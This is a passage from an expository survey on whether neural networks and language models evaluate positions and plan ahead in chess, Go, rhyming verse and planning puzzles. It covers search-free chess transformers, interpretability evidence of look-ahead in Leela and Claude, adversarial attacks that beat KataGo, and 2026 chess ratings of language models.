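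$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a score of 59%, and three pawns to 75%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 intervals and trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict which interval a move's score falls into. The largest transformer had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score, without considering the opponent's replies.

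The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which counted as solved only if it found every move of the solution. Memorization can't explain this score, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

The same network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups of players rarely meet and so their ratings may not match, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the label "grandmaster" for such networks because online blitz ratings run well above ratings from games played over a board, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time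 controls of serious tournaments. The only other games against a person that they know of are five reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). A Leela network without search won all five against a player rated above 2100.

Some of the network's failures occur because its input is the current position without the earlier ones, so it can't detect that a move will produce a draw by repetition. Others occur because Stockfish's forced mates all count as 100%, which gives a mate in three the same score as a mate in five. The network may switch from one winning plan to another at every move and never finish the game. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues' program let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave them all more than 99% and Stockfish confirmed this. The program therefore relied on a searching engine to finish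 some of its won games.

The network's strength also depends on how closely a position resembles those in its training data. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that its play drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank. The paper gives the network's standard chess rating as 2750, which differs from both figures given by Ruoss and colleagues.

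A network can judge moves without knowing which ones are legal. When Ruoss and colleagues compared the network's scores for all 1,968 possible move codes, a legal move scored highest in only 0.5% of test positions. Training had never included illegal moves, so their scores were arbitrary, and ordinary code had to supply the list of legal ones. By contrast, a network they trained to predict Stockfish's best move chose a legal move 99.5% of the time.

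### How much of the judgement comes from search

These results show that a network can evaluate a position in a single pass, but also that it does so by storing a compressed version of what Stockfish found by searching in advance. The network must compute something, because it can score positions that were not in its training data, but it learned to compute an approximation of a search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, it was rated 412 points below Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9%.

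Newer networks have reduced this gap, but their training still relies on search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) adapted the transformer to the geometry of the chessboard and trained it on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. They found that the type of network guiding Leela's search made almost no difference to the result, and concluded that the strength of the searching player matters far more. Another search-free network, in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), learned from Stockfish 17.

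Leela learns the same way as AlphaZero, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Both learn to evaluate positions from game results, but search chose the moves in those games. The table gives tournament ratings for three ways of using such networks.

| Network | Policy only, one pass | Evaluation of every legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
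| Leela, 2024 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | | 2299 | |
| Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | |

The last row comes from a separate tournament, which Monroe and colleagues put on the same scale by fixing the older network's rating at 2299. Their policy plays better than the older network while using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move.

Choosing moves by the evaluation gives better results than choosing them by the policy, but it looks one move ahead, because the program makes each legal move and evaluates the resulting position. A real search adds another 440 to 480 points. The difference is much larger in Go, where AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without any. By the Elo formula, the program without search would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as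 strong as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Monroe and colleagues' network without using search at any stage. It played itself, choosing each move in a single pass, and they adjusted it according to

$$A = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

Here $v$ runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the expected score of the player to move. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the estimate for the player who just moved is $1 - v(s')$. If a player's estimate was 0.60 before the move and the opponent's is 0.30 after it, then $A$ is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10, and the move becomes more probable. Sutton describes this kind of learning, in which a rise in the evaluation reinforces a move before the game ends. The actual result enters at the final position and gradually changes the estimates for earlier positions.

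After about 2,000 training steps, the best version gained 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8. Luck probably accounts for some of the gain, since this was the best of many versions. The run was too short to tell how far such training could go, but results from the network's own search-free games added little to what it had already learned from games with search.

Chess puzzles show where one pass falls short. Miłosz and colleagues gave the original network positions with a forced mate and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate:

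| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Having more chances to make a mistake explains little of the network's decline on longer puzzles. If the network were as reliable per move as in mates in two, it would solve 97% of mates in five. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the right first move, so if the two sets of puzzles are comparable, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time. An engine that searches can find such mates by trying the moves, while the network has the same number of layers for a mate in five as for a mate in one.

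Better tactics don't always make a stronger player. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the network only on puzzles, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. Unlike puzzles, most positions have no winning move to find.

### Superhuman programs that misjudge a position

An evaluation learned from results can also be badly wrong, even in a program that searches. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group comes off the board when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. In this position, the O stones form a ring around three X stones, and more X stones surround the ring:

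```
    .  X  X  X  X  .
    X  O  O  O  O  X
    X  O  X  X  O  X
    X  O  X  .  O  X
    X  O  O  O  O  X
    .  X  X  X  X  .
```

The ring and the stones inside it have only one empty point left, the one in the middle. If O moves next, O plays there and captures the three stones, which saves the ring for the moment. If X moves next, X plays there and captures all twelve stones of the ring. An O player who understands the danger would act much earlier.

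Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, often misjudges positions that an adversary steers it into. They trained the adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving the ring exposed until it could not be saved.

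The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the same strategy, without a computer's help.

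More search doesn't reliably fix the problem, because the search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to score the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search may spend little time on the moves that threaten it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known attacks.** KataGo's developer had started some of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The updated program beat the original adversary, but a new one with a larger ring won 56% of its games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.
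- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the program could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. A new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move.
- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues built a Go program of professional strength on a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. It fell for the same kind of attack.

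People found the new attacks on rings only slightly different and no harder to answer. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never face an attack on a ring, so no result corrects its evaluation of rings as safe.

A network can misjudge rare positions even when no opponent is deliberately seeking them out. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black has to let White capture several stones and then capture White's stones in return. An AlphaZero-type network judged some of the positions almost exactly backwards, including one it scored at 0.99 for White. The study suggests that such patterns were too rare in training. A program that searched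 for a proof still solved the problem after examining about 47,000 positions.

Training an evaluation on game results doesn't guarantee that it will be correct in every position. KataGo has exact rules, a search, and an evaluation trained on millions of results, yet it still makes absurd mistakes. Marcus and others cite language models' absurd mistakes as evidence that these systems have no model of the game, but KataGo's mistakes weaken that inference.

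### What language models have in place of results

Ruoss and colleagues' network learned more like a language model than like AlphaZero. It was trained to predict labels produced by Stockfish, and its loss included no game results. The usual language-model loss worked almost as well as the variant they chose, solving 80.6% of puzzles compared with 82.0% in a smaller experiment that tested both. This contradicts the claim that a system trained only to predict can't evaluate positions well. The network's scores are still tied indirectly to the game through Stockfish's search, which applies the rules and can reach actual checkmates.

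But the labels have to be good, and ordinary text has fewer good ones. Most chess text consists of moves that people played, which are weaker labels than scores. In one comparison by Ruoss and colleagues, a network trained on Stockfish's best moves solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one trained on Stockfish's scores for about the same number of positions solved 77.5%. They think this may be largely because a best move doesn't show how good the alternatives are.

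General-purpose models learn to predict human moves well. In results that Monroe and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 predicted the move a person played in 53.7% of positions, compared with 57.1% for their own specialised network. This gives the model something like a policy, but one that imitates players, including bad ones. Chess text also contains judgements such as "White is slightly better", some of them copied from engines. A language model can produce such a judgement for any position, but it may not be accurate in new positions.

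One way to find out is to compare the model's answers with an engine's. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) builds such tests for language-based Go programs. (A group is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move, and a move is sente if the opponent has to answer it.) The tests use positions from real games in which KataGo, examining 1,000 positions for each query, confirms that one move is worth more than another. The comparison mainly uses the expected margin in points, because winning chances barely change once one side is far ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' network had the same difficulty with won positions.

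Agreement with an engine would show that a model can state a good evaluation, but not that it uses one to choose its moves. It might write "+0.7" because similar positions were annotated with that score, and choose its move in some other way. A further test would be to ask the model to score the position after each legal move and see whether it plays the move it scored highest. An engine can also misjudge a position, so a model that correctly saw the danger to a ring of stones could be marked wrong for disagreeing with KataGo.

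Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives today's language models a reward that, like $z$, depends on results, but the two signals train different things. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest method each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The average is also an evaluation learned from results, since it estimates the model's chance of solving the problem. But it evaluates only the starting point, and the method discards it after the update.

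AlphaZero's loss trains the network to evaluate every position in a game. The simple method for language models instead gives every step in a successful attempt the same credit, including a wrong turn that the model later corrected. The model may still develop an internal sense of whether an attempt is going well, because abandoning bad ideas early would earn more reward. The loss doesn't require this, so researchers would have to look for it inside the network, as they did for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT.

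The results are also less complete than in a game. The rules of chess define winning, but a set of tests checks only some of what a correct program should do, so a faulty program may pass. Skills rewarded in checkable tasks also may not carry over to other tasks. The chess network that improved at puzzles became a weaker player, even though both tasks use the same board and rules.

These differences shrink in chess, because the reward can be the result of the game. A developer could train a language model on won and lost games and add an evaluation of each position, as Miłosz and colleagues did for a chess network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), which studies language models trained further on chess, reports that no known language model has reached competition level by reasoning in words. It names OpenAI's o3 as the best reasoning model at the game, though newer models,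 such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, have probably overtaken it.

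## Whether language models search ahead

Chess networks that pick a move in a single pass often miss long forced mates, which a program that searches can find. A language model could look ahead in three ways. It could use information about future moves within a single pass, write out lines of play in its chain of thought, or suggest moves and judge positions for an outside program that runs the search.

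### Look-ahead inside a chess network

The best evidence for look-ahead within a single pass comes from Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network without the usual search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test how much the information stored at one square matters.

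In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. Nothing happens on h4 during the first move, but if the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move, for example one with a piece removed. Then they copied the activations for a single square at a single layer from the second run into the first and let the remaining layers run. To avoid detecting simple cues, they chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela but little on a weaker network. They also used only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, which left about 22,500.

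Copying the activations for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Switching off this connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and seem to help work out what a piece could do from its future square. A probe could read the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with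 random weights.

This is good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, at least in difficult tactical positions. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several, as a search would.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a network on 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the network's representation of the square of the third move in one line often made it more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if it compares the two. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh.

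Other results look less like search. Minimax depends on the opponent's best reply, but patching the square the opponent moved to had no significant direct effect when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Probes could still read these replies, so the network may use them in a way that patching doesn't detect. The attention heads involved also varied with the pattern of squares and with whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz couldn't determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

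Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the correct move higher but the final layer ranked another move higher. Look-ahead still seemed to work normally. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's evaluation was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

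The likely cause is a preference in the late layers for safe moves, since 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The training target was not the cause, because the search that produces Leela's training data would have put 93% of its visits on the correct move.

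Leela's look-ahead differs from a general search procedure such as alpha-beta, which applies the same routine to every position, goes deeper when it has more time, and plays the move with the best result. Leela's look-ahead has to finish within 15 layers, works differently for different patterns of moves, and is only one influence on the final choice. Leela was also trained to reproduce the results of a search, which rewards look-ahead more than predicting most text does.

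### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming verse is an exception, because a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits. Anthropic gave its model Claude a line ending in "grab it", and Claude followed it with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. They looked at features, which are patterns of activation that researchers have linked to particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the line's ending to "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also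 changed, so the choice of rhyme affected more than the last word.

*Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that when Lindsey and colleagues added the feature for another word, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time in a sample of 25 poems. It also reports that they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some features, or the model doesn't always plan.

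Later, in *What's the plan* (2026), Maar and colleagues separated planning into two parts. Forward planning is representing the rhyme in advance, and backward planning is using that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" before it. The researchers report evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

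Other studies found less evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen edited features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which changed the rhyme. But the words the edited models wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any more likely. The models had picked a rhyme early but hadn't built the line towards it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts a model as planning only if it does both, and concludes that even large models seldom plan far ahead.

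In *Where's the Plan*, Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger models. When they replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. A model can contain the information without using it, as the smallest Othello networks do with the board.

Jacopin found no sign of a planned rhyme at the line break in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing all the activations there with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When Jacopin strengthened the features for a particular word at the line break, that word nearly always became the first word of the next line, and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin thinks these results limit where Anthropic's finding applies but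 do not refute it, since Claude is far larger and the features came from a different method.

The evidence that models plan rhymes is therefore fairly strong for Claude 3.5 Haiku and mixed for smaller models. But choosing a rhyme is much simpler than searching. "Rabbit" and "habit" are two candidates, but none of these experiments shows a model working out the line each would lead to and comparing the results. The model also has no opponent whose reply could spoil its plan.

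### One model, two kinds of search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) used one model to test the other two places where look-ahead could happen. The model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini, but they trained it only on text about chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, so it can't hold a conversation.

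The model reads the position as text, with one token per square. It can also take an earlier position and a move, and write out the new position first. In either case, it then lists legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning, and names the best one. The chess estimates come from Stockfish's scores, much as in Ruoss and colleagues' network. One model thus provides a transition function, an evaluation and a policy.

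The model learned the transition function well. It wrote the next position correctly in nearly all the chess puzzles tested, and in 99.6% of cases on randomly generated boards that would never arise in normal play. The networks in earlier sections did much worse in unusual situations, but their task was harder. Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board from the whole game, whereas this model is given the current board and only has to update it by one move.

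In external search, an ordinary program runs a tree search like AlphaZero's and calls the model at each new position. Schultz and colleagues used the model instead of coded rules to supply the new positions, the legal moves and the results of finished games, except in Hex, where they used a game engine. The program excluded a branch if the model's output was badly formatted, but it could still accept a well-formatted mistake.

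| Simulations per chess move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| none | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

With 2,000 simulations, the model gained 286 rating points over playing without search, which corresponds to an expected score of about 84% against the version without search. This is a modest amount of search, since Schultz and colleagues put AlphaZero's budget at about 10,000 simulations per move. Stockfish at its highest setting, with two seconds per move, was rated 3474. The ratings are tied to a list for blitz games, but the model would be too slow to play blitz when using search.

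In internal search, the model generates the search tree itself, without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on its original data mixed with search trees written out as text, which they built using Stockfish's evaluations. Given a position, a depth and a number of moves to examine, the model writes the whole tree and then the move it chooses.

In one example, the model first prefers a move to d6. It then examines its top three moves one step further and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The simplified version below uses invented percentages and an invented third move. (The x stands for a capture.)

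```
current position      d6: 62%    xg6: 55%    e4: 50%

after d6:   new position, best reply wins 60%  ->  d6 = 40%
after xg6:  new position, best reply wins  5%  ->  xg6 = 95%
after e4:   new position, best reply wins 52%  ->  e4 = 48%

choice: xg6
```

The first line gives the model's judgement without search. To write the second, the model has to work out the position after d6 and evaluate the opponent's replies. The best reply gives the opponent a 60% chance of winning, so d6 is worth only 40% (ignoring draws). After the capture, even the best reply gives the opponent only a 5% chance. In the last line, the model picks the move with the highest value, as minimax would. The text contains all four parts of a game program, and a single network wrote it.

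Schultz and colleagues tested trees with up to four moves per position and a depth of two, which adds at most 20 positions to the current one. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. Its playing strength rose with the length of the text. The games used to measure strength ended as soon as one side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. Their ratings therefore aren't directly comparable with those for external search.

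The experiment shows that a language-model architecture can learn to write a useful search. But this model was trained on search trees in a fixed format, with evaluations from a strong engine, so the result may not extend to a general-purpose model writing about its options.

### Planning tests for general-purpose models

General-purpose models mostly face a simpler form of planning, with no opponent. PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2022), an early standard test, was based on classical planning, the study of how to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. It tested whether models could produce valid plans and the shortest ones. Blocksworld is a typical problem.

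Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose group developed PlanBench, argues that language models can propose plans but can't verify them. A model is trained on many plans and can write one that looks plausible. To verify a plan, it would have to work out the state after each action, check that the next action is possible in that state, and confirm that the final state meets the goal. Kambhampati therefore recommends an approach called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and outside programs check them.

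Tests on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, give some support for this. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports results by Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model solved about 10% to 12% of puzzles on its own. Adding outside software in an LLM-Modulo system raised that to about 43%, which still left most puzzles unsolved.

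Monti and colleagues made Sokoban as simple as possible. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The solution is to keep moving in the same direction:

```
    #########
    #@  $  .#
    #########
```

Here @ is the player, $ the box and the dot the goal. The player has to move right five times. The test used corridors 5 to 100 squares long, in steps of five, each in four orientations. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B attempted every puzzle eight times. They could reason before answering but had to give the full list of moves without outside help, and one move too many or too few counted as a failure.

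In the corridor puzzles, performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental limit on planning ahead, though they also suggest that the models lose count. A corridor has only one sensible direction, so there is nothing to plan, and the difficulty is in counting the squares and writing the same move the right number of times. A model with a 1% chance of losing count at each step would get through 25 steps 78% of the time and through 100 steps only 37% of the time.

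The explanation also fits the second experiment, in which the model described the puzzle in a formal planning language and an ordinary planner then found the shortest solution. Adding the planner improved the results only modestly. If the model miscounts the corridor in its description, the planner will solve a different puzzle from the one the model was given.

Kambhampati's claim that language models "cannot verify" is too strong. Schultz and colleagues' model applied the rules of chess correctly in at least 99.6% of single steps, so this kind of network can do what verification requires. Kambhampati is right that outside checks help, because the network isn't perfectly reliable and a long plan gives it many chances to make a mistake, while a conventional checker would be right every time.

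Training also encourages reasoning models to check their work, because catching a mistake before the final answer makes a reward more likely. The general-purpose models in these tests appeared in 2024 and 2025, so their scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 can check a plan. Sokoban scores also depend on finding a plan and keeping track of the state as well as checking the result, so a better test of Kambhampati's claim would be to give a model finished plans, some with a single faulty step, and ask which ones work.

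### Whether the written steps cause the answer

A model that writes out alternatives and then picks one may not have chosen by comparing them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the network, however, one group of features had estimated the size of the sum while another had computed its last digit. The model gave that explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but not necessarily in the way the text suggests.

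In external search, the results determine the move, because the program uses them to choose it. It's less clear whether they do in internal search. Writing longer trees led to stronger play. The model may have compared the written values, or the extra tokens may have given it more passes to compute an answer without using those values. To distinguish these explanations, one could change the opponent's chance after the capture in the example above from 5% to 80% and let the model continue. If it still chose the capture, the written comparison wouldn't have determined its move.

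Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, designed a system that depends on its written steps. They trained small language models from scratch to carry out one step of a planning procedure at a time. A surrounding program stores the text in separate blocks and shows the model only the block it needs. The model writes its actions, new instructions and a pointer to the next block. It doesn't see the earlier steps again, so any information it needs later has to be in the text.

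One of their problems is to sort a stack of pancakes by size, with the largest at the bottom, by turning over some number of pancakes from the top. The procedure brings the largest unsorted pancake to the top and then flips it into place. For four pancakes, listed from top to bottom, it goes like this:

| Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | 2 4 1 3 |
| flip the top two | 4 2 1 3 |
| flip all four | 3 1 2 4 |
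| flip the top three | 2 1 3 4 |
| flip the top two | 1 2 3 4 |

An error in a written stack would carry over into the rest of the plan. The models solved over 99% of new pancake and Blocksworld problems. On the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a pile of disks between three pegs, they averaged 92% for 1 to 15 disks. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves. Most failures came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and these failures disappeared when the researchers handled the arithmetic separately.

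Futuhi and Sturtevant attribute to Belle and Marcus (2026) the view that language models may be unable to plan without separate logical programs. These results count against that view, because the surrounding program only stores and retrieves text, while the model applies the rules and chooses the actions. But the researchers supplied the planning procedure through the training examples, and the procedures for pancakes, blocks and disks don't involve comparing alternatives. In another experiment, with mazes, the model carried out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then goes back to try another.

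General-purpose models still have difficulty following a procedure they are given. Futuhi and Sturtevant cite Shojaee and colleagues (2025), who included the correct algorithm in the prompt and found that models still failed almost completely once the puzzles became large enough. Those models had to work with all the text they had accumulated, and Futuhi and Sturtevant argue that irrelevant text makes each step more error-prone. This would explain why their own much smaller models could keep going for longer. Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Monti and colleagues, describe the written reasoning of general-purpose models as more like wandering among possible solutions than searching systematically. A model that wanders may still find the answer, but its failure to find a better move, unlike that of a completed search, is little evidence that none exists.

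## How general-purpose language models play chess and unfamiliar games

General-purpose language models used to play chess badly. When people had ChatGPT play Stockfish in late 2022, it made many elementary blunders and illegal moves, according to The Spectator's *LLM chess*. In June 2025 ChatGPT lost to a chess program for the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977. That August the competition site Kaggle held a tournament for eight language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. The models played from text alone, without tools or software to check their moves. Chessdom gives an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok.

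Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models in *LLM Chess*. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, but only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. Against a chess engine set to various levels, o3 at its low reasoning setting earned a rating of 758, more than 900 points below the figure given above. A language model's rating therefore means little without a description of the test.

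### Playing strength in late 2026

In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues published ratings for three newer models, all set to reason at length. Each model played four games against each of eight engines, two after a standard king's pawn opening and two after a queen's pawn opening. Before every move, the model received the current and previous positions in FEN, a code that describes a position in one line of text, where "R7" means a row with a white rook on the first square and seven empty squares. The models had no list of legal moves and no tools.

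The engines put the results in proportion, because some of them were versions of Stockfish that could examine only a few positions per move:

| Player | Rating, anchored to Lichess |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess, blitz | 2730 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
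| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Stockfish, 10 positions per move | 1978 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would beat most people who play chess online, but it would score only about 9% against a Stockfish that examines 1,000 positions per move. The Stockfish team says the program can examine 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, so 1,000 positions would take two millionths of a second. Each model played only 32 games, so the 130-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol is too small to establish which is stronger.

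Bhaskar and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 ordinary positions from human games. The models had to name the best move and write out the moves they expected to come after it. A move counted as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice.

| Model | Puzzles: sound first move | Puzzles: no mistake in the line | Ordinary positions: sound first move | Ordinary positions: no mistake in the line |
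|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 86.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 73.6% | 47.1% |

When Gemini's first move in a puzzle was sound, the rest of its line had no mistakes about 81% of the time. During a game, the surrounding program supplies each new position, but in the puzzles the model had to work out the position after each move itself. These lines are therefore better evidence than the games that the models can apply the rules and follow a changing board, at least for a few moves. However, the models chose how long to make their lines, and a shorter line has fewer moves that could be mistakes.

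Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) rules out remembered positions more thoroughly. Its 100 puzzles come from games that begin with six random moves by each side, after which Stockfish plays at a randomly chosen strength. Each puzzle has one best move, which the player in that game had missed, and Epoch removed the most obvious captures. The models get the position in FEN and can write up to a million tokens before they submit a move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. Five human players tried 20 puzzles each. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, both solved 75%, and the other three solved between 40% and 50%. Their sample was slightly harder than the full set, and each puzzle changed a player's score by five percentage points.

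### A second ranking

ChessBenchLLM, a public ranking, covers models released up to November 2026. For every move, the model receives the position in FEN, a text drawing of the board, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning, but no list of legal moves. A model that plays an illegal move gets one chance to correct it, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The ratings approximate Lichess ratings for slow games. In the table, the words after a model's name show how much it was set to reason.

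| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
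| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Random mover | 400 (fixed) | | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% |

The top models' intervals overlap so much that nobody can tell from these games whether Gemini 4 Carbon plays better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is nine months older. A rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2130 on the FIDE scale and GPT-6 Astra at about 1760. The site's author predicts that the models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. The attacks on KataGo make this plausible, since amateurs could learn to beat a program far stronger than any of these models.

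The two rankings give Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same rating, 2201 and 2178, but their ratings of GPT-5.6 Sol differ by almost 500 points. A general difference between the scales would have shifted both models' ratings, and the gap is too large to be chance. The rankings used different prompts and opponents, and one setup may suit GPT-5.6 Sol much less than the other. A language model's rating applies to the model and its prompt together, whereas Stockfish plays equally well whichever program passes it the position.

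GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, writes no chain of thought, yet it places above GPT-5.6 Sol in this ranking. GPT-5 with its reasoning switched off is rated only 220. The older model may play better because its training text contained unusually many chess games. That would fit the results for models trained on game records, which learn to play quite well from prediction alone, given enough games. Either way, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct shows that a general-purpose model can play legal and reasonable chess without writing out any analysis, though most of its successors can't.

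### Illegal moves

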